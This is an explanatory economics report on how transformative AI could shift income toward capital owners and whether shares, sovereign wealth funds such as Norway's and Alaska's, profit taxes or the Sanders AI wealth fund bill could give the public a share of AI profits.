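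Human thinking is spread fairly evenly because everyone has one brain. Capital is much more unequal because people can accumulate and inherit it without limit, and AI software is the most concentrated of all because a handful of companies own the leading models. Inequality therefore rises when income shifts from people to capital, even if nobody buys or sells any assets. As an invented example, suppose inequality is 1 for human thinking (V_H) and 20 for capital (V_K), and that AI software and the overlap are negligible. With a capital share of 30%, overall inequality (V) is 0.09 × 20 + 0.49 × 1 ≈ 2.3. With a capital share of 60%, it is 0.36 × 20 + 0.16 × 1 ≈ 7.4.

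If some essential work still needs people, Growiec and colleagues expect income inequality to rise for a time, as income flows to the owners of AI software, and then to fall back towards its earlier level. If AI can do all essential work, they expect income inequality to rise towards the level of inequality in capital ownership and stay there. It may exceed that level at first, while a large share of income goes to software owners.

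Growiec and colleagues assume that inequality within each factor stays constant unless policy changes it, whereas Trammell and Patel expect V_K to keep growing because of differences in saving and returns. On the first view, a society could keep inequality low by spreading ownership widely once and preventing people from selling or accumulating those stakes, but on the second it would have to keep redistributing.

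### Countries with few AI shares

Inequality inside a country can be low even when most of the gains go abroad. Growiec and colleagues call the foreign-owned fraction of a country's capital ζ (zeta). Suppose ζ is 0.8, output is 100 and wages are 60% of output. Residents get 60 in wages and 8 from capital, for a total of 68. If automation then doubles output to 200 and cuts wages to 20% of output, residents get 40 in wages and 32 from capital, for a total of 72, which is only 6% more than before.

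As ζ approaches 1, capital income drops out of the formula for domestic inequality because its recipients live elsewhere. A low Gini coefficient would then be a poor guide to how well a country was doing. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to residents whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems keep the income.

Over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Rich countries have to invent new technology to grow, while poor countries can import existing machines and methods that make their underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel report that Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that this source of catch-up growth will end once capital can replace labour. A large workforce would no longer attract investment. To a first approximation, a country with a tenth as much capital per person as another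 would have a tenth of its income per person, and the gap would persist.

Poor countries might still attract robot factories, which wouldn't depend on a skilled local workforce. These countries' output could then catch up while their residents' income did not, because foreign investors would own the factories. Some countries could earn more from natural resources, and American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf states partly because of their oil. But natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income. In many developing countries, foreigners also own much of this wealth, including about half in South Africa.

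Growiec and colleagues leave out the opposite case, in which residents own capital abroad. If the residents in the example above also owned foreign shares whose income rose from 10 to 40, their total income would rise from 78 to 112, or 44% instead of 6%. Foreign investors already hold a third of listed American shares, so part of the profit from American AI companies goes to other countries. Little of it goes to the poorest countries, because they had very little savings to invest.

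## Whether buying shares now would protect people

Most people own few shares, but someone with savings could buy more before AI takes their job and hope the shares rise as their wage disappears. Whether that works depends on the price they pay and how much AI companies eventually earn.

### Why a correct forecast may not pay

Suppose a company's shares cost $100 each and earn $2 a year (the numbers are invented). Investors are paying 50 times the yearly profit because they expect it to grow quickly. A saver buys a share, correctly predicting that AI will triple the profit within ten years. At the end of the ten years the share earns $6 a year, but investors now expect only ordinary growth and pay 20 times profit, so the share is worth $120. The saver has gained 1.8% a year before dividends. If investors still paid 50 times profit, the share would be worth $300 and the gain would be 11.6%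 a year.

The saver's forecast was right, but the original price already reflected it. It is hard to judge how much growth an AI company's share price reflects, because so much of the company's value depends on profits far in the future. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes part of the rise in share prices to good earnings, but finds that valuations have also become more stretched on some measures. The long-term earnings forecasts behind AI share prices are highly uncertain, and depend on companies finishing their data centres, continuing to raise money and finding enough customers.

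Warnings like this are a poor guide to timing. In December 2025 the Bank of England had already compared American share valuations to those before the dot-com crash, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. AI shares rose further over the next six months.

### Companies that do not exist yet

Nobody can buy shares in a company that hasn't been founded, even if today's shares are fairly priced. New companies may earn much of the profit from AI, partly by taking business from companies that savers already own. Economists call this displacement risk. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan, 2012) describes a model in which innovation lowers the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Today's investors and workers can't insure themselves by agreeing with future founders to share the gains, since some of those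 founders are still children.

An index fund buys shares in the new companies once they join its index, but its investors have to pay for them. If an investor owns 1% of a market worth $100 billion, and new companies worth $5 billion then join, the investor still has $1 billion but owns only 0.95% of the market. To hold a little of every company, the investor must sell some old shares to buy the new ones.

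Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues found in *Drifting apart* (2015) that dividends per share of the S&P 500 grew about 2% a year more slowly than total American dividends, largely because new companies entered the index. Over 30 years, that gap would cut an index investor's fraction of all dividends by about 45% if the investor spent the dividends instead of reinvesting them. Some of the new companies had been in business for years before they joined the index, so the gap probably overstates how much start-ups took from existing firms.

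The same paper estimates that about a third of the extra return that American shares earned over safe investments from 1966 to 2012 compensated shareholders for displacement risk. So displacement is compatible with the stock market's excellent long-run record, but it makes existing shares do badly when disruption is greatest, which is also when many workers could lose their wages.

Buying only innovative companies would not remove the problem. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) argues that part of the gain goes to innovators, who can't sell claims on ideas they haven't had yet. For example, a researcher who will have a billion-dollar idea in 2030 can't sell a piece of it today, and in 2030 can demand a large stake in whichever company develops it.

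Some direct evidence also suggests that innovation elsewhere hurts existing firms. Kogan, Li and Papanikolaou (2025) compared the text of firms' innovations and found that when major innovators work on technology similar to a firm's, that firm's profit growth tends to fall over the next seven years. The effect is stronger for firms that innovate little themselves.

### AI shares as insurance

If AI threatens people's wages, they might want AI shares even at a price so high that the average return is poor, just as they buy fire insurance although most houses never burn down. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026), an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, uses a model to estimate how much this demand could add to AI share prices. The model has a typical household and a separate group of AI owners. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity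 that makes the economy richer but shifts consumption from the household to the AI owners.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| η | Rise in total consumption in a singularity | 50% |
| φ | Fraction of its former share of consumption that the household keeps | 0.5 |
| θ | AI companies' fraction of all dividends beforehand | 15% |
| Δθ | Fraction of other companies' dividends that shifts to AI companies | 20% |
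| γ | The household's aversion to risk | 4 |
| g | Growth in a year without a singularity | 2% |
| β | Value the household puts on next year's wellbeing relative to this year's | 0.96 |
| p | Chance of a singularity each year | 0.1% to 1% |
| ξ | Chance that a singularity causes human extinction | 0% to 20% |

If people survive the singularity, its effects in the baseline, leaving out the year's ordinary growth, are

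- household consumption: 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times its old level, a fall of 25%
- AI companies' fraction of dividends: 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.32
- AI dividends: (0.32 / 0.15) × 1.5 = 3.2 times their old level
- other dividends: (0.68 / 0.85) × 1.5 = 1.2 times their old level

AI shares therefore pay the most when the household is poorest. With a risk aversion of 4, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to consumption to the power −4. After a 25% fall in consumption, an extra dollar is worth 0.75^(−4) ≈ 3.16 times as much to the household as before, so the household will pay a lot for a share that pays out then.

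A share's price-dividend ratio is its price divided by its yearly dividend. In this model, the ratio would be about 9.5 for both AI shares and other shares if a singularity were impossible. The ratios rise as a singularity becomes more likely, especially for AI shares.

| Chance of a singularity each year | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
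| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Chen's paper also has a simple formula for the ratios, but it is only approximate for AI shares. With a 1% chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, the formula gives a ratio of about 76 instead of 26.5. It assumes that every later singularity would also raise AI dividends 3.2-fold, but a second one would raise them only about 2.1-fold because AI companies would already pay a third of all dividends.

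This insurance is expensive. At a ratio of 26.5, AI shares return about 5.8% in a year without a singularity, compared with 9.7% for other shares. The owner gives up almost 4 percentage points a year for protection against an event with a 1% annual chance. When a singularity happens, the price of AI shares rises about 2.4-fold. The price rises less than the dividends because the next singularity would help AI shares less.

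### Why the insurance stays partial

In Chen's model, the household's losses are mostly wages, and it can't sell its future wages in advance. It also can't buy the founders' stakes and other private shares that gain the most. If it could, Chen argues, it would be fully insured, and most of the extra price of AI shares would disappear.

Households can't all protect themselves at once by buying more listed AI shares. One household can buy them from another, but if all households want more, the price rises until they are content with what they already hold. A high price is therefore a sign of strong demand for protection, not of how much protection people have.

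The model can't be used to work out how much a given portfolio would help, because it assumes that consumption falls by 25% after counting the household's income from shares. Its prices are also only roughly comparable to real ones. American shares trade at perhaps 50 to 100 times their yearly dividends, far above most of the ratios in the table. Chen's paper notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, partly because of faster earnings growth. The paper doesn't show that investors buy AI shares as insurance.

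AI agents wrote the body of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen wrote the preface, and says there that one result, Proposition 3, is incorrect as written. According to Proposition 3, a household that strongly dislikes risk would block AI development even when the total gains exceed the losses, because it can't insure itself. Chen explains that this holds only if extinction risk is left out. The share prices don't depend on Proposition 3, and solving the model's pricing equation does give the ratios above.

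### How interest rates could lower share prices

Transformative AI could also make shares cheaper, even if it raises profits, by raising interest rates. A profit of $100 in 20 years is worth $55 today at an interest rate of 3%, but only $15 at 10%. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that interest rates rise if people expect either much faster growth or human extinction. People who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now, and people who expect extinction have little reason to save at all.

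For a company whose dividends grow as fast as the economy, a standard model gives

price / yearly dividend = 1 / (r − g)

r = ρ + g / ε

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth rate, ρ is people's impatience, and ε is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ε is below 1, faster growth raises the interest rate by more than it raises dividend growth, so the share price falls. If ε is above 1, the share price rises.

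| Elasticity (ε) | Price-dividend ratio at 2% growth | Price-dividend ratio at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |

Economists disagree about the true value of ε. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1, which would make share prices fall sharply on news of faster growth. But in their own data, real interest rates rise by about half a percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. That implies an ε of nearly 2, which would make share prices rise, though Chow and colleagues don't put much weight on the exact figure.

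AI companies' profits could grow much faster than the economy, which would help to offset the effect of higher interest rates on their share prices. Companies that gain nothing from AI would have no such offset. An index fund holds both, so AI could lower the value of a large part of the fund even as the fund's AI shares rise.

So far, interest rates have fallen around major AI model releases, whereas this theory predicts they would rise if AI progress made investors expect much faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, found that US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around major releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this means that investors lowered their forecasts of growth, their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, or both.

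The extreme outcomes are "doom", in which humanity dies out, and "bliss", in which material scarcity ends. Both have the same effect on asset prices, because what anyone owns doesn't matter in either case. The study gives no sign that AI progress was hurting share prices through higher interest rates. But it covers only two years and predates the most capable current models, and other news could have moved yields around the same dates.

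### Booms and falls in technological revolutions

Early investors in a successful technology have often suffered large losses. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, quote The Economist's account of how share valuations peaked in 1901 and real share prices then fell 70% by 1920. Electricity and cars helped to drive prices up again in the 1920s, but after 1929 real prices fell 80% in three years, so an investor who had bought at the peak needed them to rise fivefold to break even.

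Pástor and Veronesi offer an explanation for these falls that doesn't require investors to have paid irrationally high prices, as they would in a bubble. At first, a new technology is a small part of the economy, so its failure would hurt only the few companies that use it. Investors can spread this risk across many shares and don't demand much extra return for it. As the technology succeeds, the whole economy comes to depend on it, and investors can no longer avoid the risk by diversifying. They then demand a higher return, which lowers share prices, so good news about the technology raises prices early on but can lower them later.

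The researchers found patterns that fit this account in two American technological revolutions. Railway shares fell more than other shares before and during 1857, around the time railways became central to the economy. During the internet boom and crash, the Nasdaq's sensitivity to movements in the whole market doubled between 1997 and 2002, and its volatility tripled.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, give good reasons to doubt this explanation. They reran the original model and found that it produces a fall in share prices only if the technology must be adopted on one preset date or never. Just before that date, a little good news can tip the decision towards adoption and sharply increase the risk. If companies can adopt whenever they like, the risk builds up gradually and share prices rise throughout.

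They also found that dot-com companies' profitability fell along with their share prices, whereas Pástor and Veronesi's theory requires good news about profits while prices fall. For companies held by five AI-focused funds, profitability and share prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025.

A crash in AI shares seems more likely to come from disappointing profits than from the technology's success. The Bank of England says that concentrated portfolios and borrowing by hedge funds could make such a fall worse. Shares might recover later, but a worker who has lost their job may have to sell while prices are low to pay the rent.

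### Whether shareholders would keep the profits

A share is valuable only if its owner can collect part of the profit. Chow and colleagues think a government might nationalise, or try to nationalise, a company that developed transformative AI to spread the benefits more widely. This risk is probably greatest when AI profits are very large and many people have lost their wages, which is when savers would be relying on their shares.

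A tax would be less drastic, and Chen's model shows how it could lower share prices while making most people safer. Suppose total consumption grows by half after the singularity, but the household's share falls from 70% to 35%, leaving 65% for the AI owners. Without a tax, the household's consumption falls by 25%. A 30% tax on the owners raises 19.5% of total consumption. The government loses 15% of this revenue to waste and gives the rest to the household, which then has about 52% of the total. The household's consumption is then 11% higher than before the singularity.

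People who expected this policy would need AI shares much less as insurance. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, the model's pricing equation puts AI shares at about 11 times their dividends, down from 26.5. Anyone who bought at the old price would lose about 60% once investors expected the policy, even though the model's tax doesn't fall on listed companies' dividends. A tax that also reduced those dividends would lower the price further.

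A saver with a small portfolio might still gain from the policy overall, because the public payments could exceed the loss on their shares. But if the United States taxed its AI companies and paid the money to Americans, a shareholder in Greece would bear part of the cost and receive nothing.

Shareholders could also lose control of the companies they own. A company's directors normally decide whether to pay a dividend, and small shareholders depend on votes and courts to stop insiders from keeping the money. The ruling elite with a robotic army that Trammell and Patel worry about would have little reason to respect an index fund's property rights, because it would no longer need popular support. Nobody can reliably estimate this risk, and historical stock returns help little because the situation would be new.

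### Whom a share portfolio would protect

The baseline of Chen's model gives a rough idea of how much someone would need to invest. A worker who earns $60,000 a year and expects a singularity to halve those earnings would need an extra $30,000 a year in dividends to make up the loss without selling any shares. The table assumes a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction risk.

| Shares bought beforehand | Rise in dividends | Yearly dividends needed beforehand | Cost |
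|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies only | 3.2-fold | $13,600 | $361,000 |
| The whole market | 1.5-fold | $60,000 | $917,000 |
| All other companies | 1.2-fold | $150,000 | $2.0 million |

AI shares look like by far the cheapest protection, but only because the model assumes buyers know which companies will gain. The whole-market portfolio doesn't require that knowledge, but it costs two and a half times as much. The worker could invest less by planning to sell shares gradually, though the money might then run out.

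With $20,000 in AI shares, the same worker would get about $1,700 a year in extra dividends, or less than 6% of the lost wage. Someone with no savings would have to borrow to buy shares, and would still owe the money if the shares fell.

An index fund is a reasonable choice for people with substantial savings. It gives them some of the gains if AI does better than investors expect, and they can wait out a fall in prices. But people who live on their wages have the most to lose from automation, and they can buy the fewest shares to protect themselves. They would need somebody to give them shares or an income.

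## What a sovereign wealth fund adds to taxing profits

A government can give people without savings a claim on AI profits by owning shares on their behalf, or by taxing profits and spending the revenue on them. Many governments already own shares through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests for a country's or region's residents. These funds manage more than $15 trillion worldwide, according to the German broadcaster DW. Norway has the largest, and Alaska's pays residents in cash.

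### How Norway's fund works

Norway set up its Government Pension Fund Global in 1990 to invest the state's income from oil and gas. Each year the government uses part of this income to cover the gap between its other revenue and its spending, and puts the rest into the fund. If the income doesn't cover the gap, the government withdraws money from the fund. The fund invests only abroad, so that the money doesn't overheat Norway's small economy.

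Parliament wrote the fund's legal framework, the finance ministry sets its strategy, and Norges Bank Investment Management, a division of the central bank, buys the investments. The managers have little freedom to pick stocks because they must stay close to an index the ministry chose. At the end of June 2026, the fund had 72% of its money in shares, 26% in bonds, and the rest in property and renewable energy, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026).

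The fund was then worth 22,683 billion kroner, or about $2.3 trillion. It lost 0.5% in the third quarter because rising interest rates lowered the value of its bonds, and ended September at 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Prospect puts the fund's value at more than $390,000 per Norwegian. Between 1996 and June 2026, the government paid in 6,285 billion kroner and took out 687 billion, while investment returns added 15,210 billion, about two-thirds of the fund's value.

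A spending rule limits the budget gap to around 3% of the fund's value, which the IMF describes as the fund's expected long-run return after inflation. If the fund earns r after inflation and the government spends s, then without new oil money

yearly growth of the fund after inflation ≈ r − s

From 1998 to mid-2026 the fund earned 4.5% a year after inflation and costs. If that return continued, the government could spend 3% of the fund every year forever, and the fund would still grow by about 1.5% a year.

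Norway's government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner from its sovereign wealth fund in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026). The total is roughly $10,500 per person, but it goes into the ordinary budget rather than to individuals. Money from the fund was expected to cover 26.8% of government spending in 2026 (Norwegian government, *Fiscal policy in 2026*).

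### Alaska's cash dividend

Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund and forbids spending the principal. State law limits yearly withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. The legislature then divides the money between the state budget and an equal dividend for each resident.

The dividend has recently been around $1,000 a year. The fund held more than $80 billion in 2025, or about $110,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents, so a 5% withdrawal would be more than $5,000 per person. Most of the withdrawal therefore goes to the state budget, as all of it does in Norway.

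### How much of AI a broad fund owns

Norway's fund owns shares in about 7,100 companies and holds, on average, 1.5% of every listed company in the world. Its four largest holdings in June 2026 are all closely linked to AI. The kroner values below come from Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026), and the stakes from Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026).

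| Company | Value of the holding | Share of the fund | Stake in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 612 billion kroner | 2.7% | 1.28% |
| Apple | 522 billion kroner | 2.3% | 1.24% |
| Alphabet | 499 billion kroner | 2.2% | 1.17% |
| Microsoft | 347 billion kroner | 1.5% | 1.27% |

The fund also owned 1.7% of TSMC and large holdings in Amazon, Broadcom, Samsung and the Korean memory maker SK hynix. Ten companies contributed 857 billion of the 1,753 billion kroner that the fund earned in the first half of 2026, according to the figures in Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026). Samsung contributed the most, followed by SK hynix, TSMC and the American memory maker Micron. Nvidia, the fund's largest holding, came ninth. A government that had bought only Nvidia and the leading American AI developers would have missed most of these gains.

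A fund that buys only national champions, the large domestic companies that a government wants to support, could miss the profits from AI. Besides its global fund, Norway has one that invests mainly at home. Its manager, Folketrygdfondet, has 11% of its share portfolio in the oil company Equinor, 9% in the bank DNB and 5% in the defence group Kongsberg, according to Folketrygdfondet's *Portfolio overview* (2026). The home fund's largest holdings would do little to give Norwegians a share of AI profits. The home fund did better than the global fund in the first half of 2026, returning 7.4% according to European Pensions' *Government Pension Fund Norway returns 7.4% in H1* (2026), compared with 6.2% in kroner for the global fund, but half a year is too short to show which strategy is better.

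The global fund isn't allowed to buy private equity, so it couldn't invest directly in Anthropic before the IPO and still can't invest directly in OpenAI. If it kept its 1.17% of Alphabet, which owns 13.4% of Anthropic, it has an indirect claim on about 0.16% of Anthropic.

To share fully in the gains of the most successful companies, a fund has to hold large positions in them. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) compares versions of the Norwegian fund's index that cap the weight of any single company. Since 1994, lower caps had consistently produced lower returns because the index held less of the most successful companies. The bank advised against a cap. But the largest companies did unusually well over this period, and the bank notes that about a decade of weak returns followed each of two earlier peaks of concentration in the American market.

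The central bank also estimated that if AI failed to deliver the productivity gains investors expect, the fund would lose 35% of its value and the shares it holds would lose 53%, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. A similar test a year earlier had put the fund's loss at 18%. A 35% loss from the September value would lower the annual spending that the 3% rule allows from about 660 billion kroner to 430 billion. The rule is flexible in a recession, so the government wouldn't have to cut spending all at once, but Norway's public services now depend partly on the success of AI companies.

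### Where an AI fund would get its money

Norway's fund turned one public asset into another. The state already owned the oil, so when it sold a barrel for $80 and bought $80 of shares, Norwegians were no poorer, and that part of their wealth no longer depended on the price of oil. No government owns AI profits the way Norway owned its oil. To build an AI fund, a government has to borrow, use tax revenue, require companies to hand over shares, or persuade them to give shares away.

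A fund that spent 3% of its assets each year would need $11 trillion to pay 340 million Americans $1,000 a year each. That is about a sixth of the value of all the shares that American households own. Prospect notes that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. The fund would need about $40 trillion to replace even a tenth of those earnings.

If a government borrows to buy shares, the public gains only the difference between the return on the shares and the interest on the debt. A government that borrows $100 billion at 4% and buys shares that return 7% gains $3 billion a year, or about $9 per American. If the shares fall by 35%, it loses $35 billion and still owes $4 billion in interest. A government can usually borrow at a lower rate than a household, and it can share the gains with people who own no stocks. But the extra return compensates for risk, and taxpayers would bear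 that risk. A crash in AI shares would probably also reduce tax revenue, so the government would have less money coming in when it took the losses. The United States already runs a deficit, so economists on both left and right have warned that a national fund would mean more debt.

Tax revenue doesn't have this problem, but a fund paid for by taxes can't replace taxing profits. It only changes when people get the money. The government could pay out $100 billion of revenue immediately, at about $290 per American, or invest it and pay each person about $9 a year indefinitely. Saving makes most sense when the revenue is temporary, as it is with oil.

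Requiring companies to hand over shares is effectively a tax paid in shares. Gifts cost the public nothing directly, but the companies decide how much to give and may want something in return. Several American proposals in 2026 relied on one or the other.

### How a tax can copy a shareholding

A tax on profits can give the public almost exactly what it would get from owning shares. The clearest case is a cash-flow tax, which applies to the money a firm takes in minus the money it spends, so the firm can deduct the full cost of an investment in the year it spends the money.

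Suppose the tax rate is 25% and a firm invests $100 million in a project. Writing off the full cost lowers its tax bill by $25 million, so the state has in effect paid a quarter of the cost. If the project brings in cash with a present value (its value in today's money) of $300 million, the state collects $75 million in tax. A state that bought a 25% stake in the project would also pay $25 million and receive $75 million, and if the project failed and brought in nothing, the state would lose $25 million either way.

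| | Project worth $300 million | Project worth $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| State pays | $25 million | $25 million |
| State receives | $75 million | $10 million |
| State's gain or loss | +$50 million | −$15 million |
| Firm's gain or loss | +$150 million | −$45 million |

In general, for a tax rate t, an investment I and a present value V,

state's gain = t × (V − I)

firm's gain = (1 − t) × (V − I)

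The firm gains whenever V is larger than I, with or without the tax, so the tax doesn't discourage any project that was worth doing. The tax raises nothing on average from a project that earns only an ordinary return, where V equals I. In this respect the state is like an investor who buys shares at a fair price.

If the state instead takes a quarter of the shares and pays nothing towards the cost, the firm spends the full $100 million and keeps 75% of the value. A project worth $120 million would leave it with $90 million, so it wouldn't invest. Taking shares in companies that have already built their data centres avoids this problem, because they can't undo the investment. A new cash-flow tax would likewise take part of the income from old investments, whose cost firms never deducted from it. In both cases, though, companies might invest less if they expected the government to take more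 later.

### Where real taxes differ from a stake

The tax in this example corresponds to a stake without votes. Ordinary shares usually carry votes, and Norges Bank Investment Management voted on 75,757 resolutions in the first half of 2026. It owns around 1.5% of each company, so it can rarely decide the outcome. A government that owned a quarter of an AI developer would have much more influence.

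Prospect worries that a government that owns shares in a company would be reluctant to regulate it, because the company's success makes the government richer, and points out that Norway still issues licences to drill for oil in the Arctic. But a 25% tax gives a government the same financial interest in profits as a 25% stake. The conflict is probably worse when a government owns shares in only a few companies, because it then loses more than it would under a general tax if a regulation moves business from those companies to others.

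A fund's access to foreign profits matters most for countries without large AI companies. Greece can't tax what Nvidia earns in the United States, but it can buy Nvidia shares and receive part of those profits after the American government has taxed them.

Companies can also keep profits from tax authorities more easily than from their shareholders. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion but reports $6 billion of it in a tax haven. A 25% tax on the remaining $4 billion raises $1 billion. A sovereign wealth fund with a 25% stake has a claim on $2.5 billion, because its share of the profit doesn't depend on where the company reports it.

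Real taxes treat losses less generously than the cash-flow tax does. Governments usually don't refund a quarter of a start-up's losses but let it deduct them from later profits, so a start-up that fails gets nothing back. The state therefore takes its full share of profits while bearing a smaller share of losses, which favours large companies that have other profits to deduct losses from. Many tax systems also spread the write-off for equipment over several years, so the state's contribution arrives late.

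A shareholder gains as soon as investors expect higher profits, whereas a government that taxes profits has to wait until companies earn them. Anthropic's valuation, for example, rose about fourfold between February and November 2026, while the company was still unprofitable. A public stake would have risen too, while a tax on profits would have raised little or nothing. Norway's fund gets most of its return from rising share prices. In 2025, dividends were only 277 billion of the 2,115 billion kroner it earned on shares. But paper gains can disappear, and a government that spends them early may have to cut back later.

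### Which taxes would keep working

Governments could also tax the computers, robots or software that AI depends on. Growiec and colleagues rank these options by their long-run effect on inequality, assuming that the government pays out the revenue equally to everyone. They also include universal basic capital, which gives every person income-earning assets. The ranking is the same whether AI can do all of the economy's essential tasks or only some.

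| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including computing hardware and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build computing hardware and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI software, such as a token tax | Unchanged | Unchanged |

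A token tax charges for each token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. It ranks last because AI software's share of income eventually shrinks in this economic model. As an invented example, if AI software earned 20% of national income at first and 1% later, a 25% tax on it would raise 5% of national income at first but only 0.25% later. Early on, a token tax could reduce inequality even more than a capital tax, because so few people own the software. A government could treat this revenue like oil money and save it in a fund before it runs out.

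The ranking depends on software losing its share of income. If one company kept the best AI model to itself for decades, taxing software might work for much longer. The comparison is also little help in estimating how much each tax would slow growth, because the economic model doesn't specify how people save or how firms compete.

Permits might be harder to evade than a tax on capital. Under a proposal by Larsen and colleagues that the paper discusses, countries would cap the production of robots and computing hardware, sell permits to the highest bidders and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would have to pay before building the machines, so they couldn't avoid the charge by hiding profits afterwards. The scheme would require close monitoring and an agreement between countries. Land and energy are easier to tax, since land can't move abroad and electricity use is already metered, but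 their share of income may be too small.

Consumption taxes could be more useful during the transition than their place in the table suggests. Growiec and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood argue for giving these taxes a primary role in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). A constant consumption tax doesn't penalise saving. With a 25% sales tax, someone with $1,000 can buy $800 of goods today, or save the money at 5% and buy $840 of goods next year, which is still 5% more. A 25% tax on the investment return would lower the gain to 3.75%.

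Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax alone would take a larger share from them, though equal payments to everyone could more than offset this. A more fundamental problem would arise if AI systems used much of the economy's output for something other than human consumption, such as building more AI. The tax would miss that output, and Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments would then have to tax capital directly.

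### Whether to tax or own

For a country that is home to large AI companies, taxing profits has big practical advantages. It needs no money in advance, and it reaches private companies such as OpenAI, which Norway's fund can't buy. It also works if a government acts late. A tax passed in 2035 would still collect part of the profits in 2036, but a fund that started buying in 2035 would pay prices that already reflected those profits. The government also doesn't have to guess which companies will succeed, because it taxes whichever ones make money, including those that don't exist yet.

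The public may keep its part of the gains for longer by owning shares than by taxing profits. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby for public payments that grow more slowly than profits, whereas income from shares rises with profits automatically. Korinek and Lockwood also see broad ownership as insurance. If AI turns out to be more profitable than expected, the public receives more without a new tax that might drive capital abroad.

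A fund is also more visible than a line in the tax code. Residents can look up what it owns, and they may notice if politicians try to take it away. But this doesn't always protect the payments. Alaska's constitution protected the principal of the state's fund but not the dividend paid to residents. The governor cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year.

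Foreign shares have a different weakness. Norway has 55% of its fund in the United States (Skjeseth 2026, *Norway $2.3 trillion fund posts best quarter since 2020*), where Norwegians have no vote on how the government treats AI companies. In January 2026 the fund's expert advisers warned that its investments abroad could face higher taxes and, in the most extreme case, confiscation.

A country without AI companies of its own may have to accept this risk. It could tax consumption and any data centres on its land, but it would have to own part of American, Korean or Taiwanese companies to receive a share of what they earn in their own countries. Norway could afford to buy shares in foreign companies because it had income from oil.

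## Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

A government can acquire shares without buying them if companies have to issue them or choose to give them away. This transfers wealth from existing shareholders to the public, and also gives the public exposure to AI profits. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed taking half of every large AI company in the United States, and OpenAI reportedly offered the government about 5% of itself. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argued against an AI wealth fund in October, when the fund was still only an idea. Neither transfer seems to have happened since.

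### The Sanders bill

AI developers trained their models on books, journalism, computer code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying the people who produced them. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is therefore built on a public resource, and compares the wealth it generates to Norway's oil wealth. This is a good reason to make developers pay something, but it doesn't explain why the public's share should be half, or why only Americans should receive the money when people all over the world wrote the training data.

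Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate on June 18. It applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from one or more of these businesses:

- AI data centres
- chips, networking equipment and other hardware for AI
- AI models that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train
- robots that use AI to work partly or wholly without human control

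The bill therefore covers chipmakers such as Nvidia as well as developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that crosses the $200 million threshold later would owe the tax at that point.

Each company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the total. If a company has N shares and the government is to own a fraction f, then

new shares = N × f / (1 − f)

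To give the Treasury a 50% stake, a company would have to double its number of shares, which would halve every existing owner's fraction of the company. The Treasury would get half of each class of shares, so founders couldn't keep control through a special class with extra votes. A 5% stake would require only one new share for every 19 existing ones.

The bill would keep the public's stake at 50% permanently, although Sanders calls the measure a one-time tax. Whenever a company issued more shares, to investors or to its own staff, it would have to give the fund the same number for free. This could make it much harder to raise money. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that is worth exactly what it cost. The company is now worth $110 billion. The fund owns $55 billion of this and the new investors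 own $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private investors with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. Those earlier investors break even only if the data centre is worth at least $20 billion, twice its cost.

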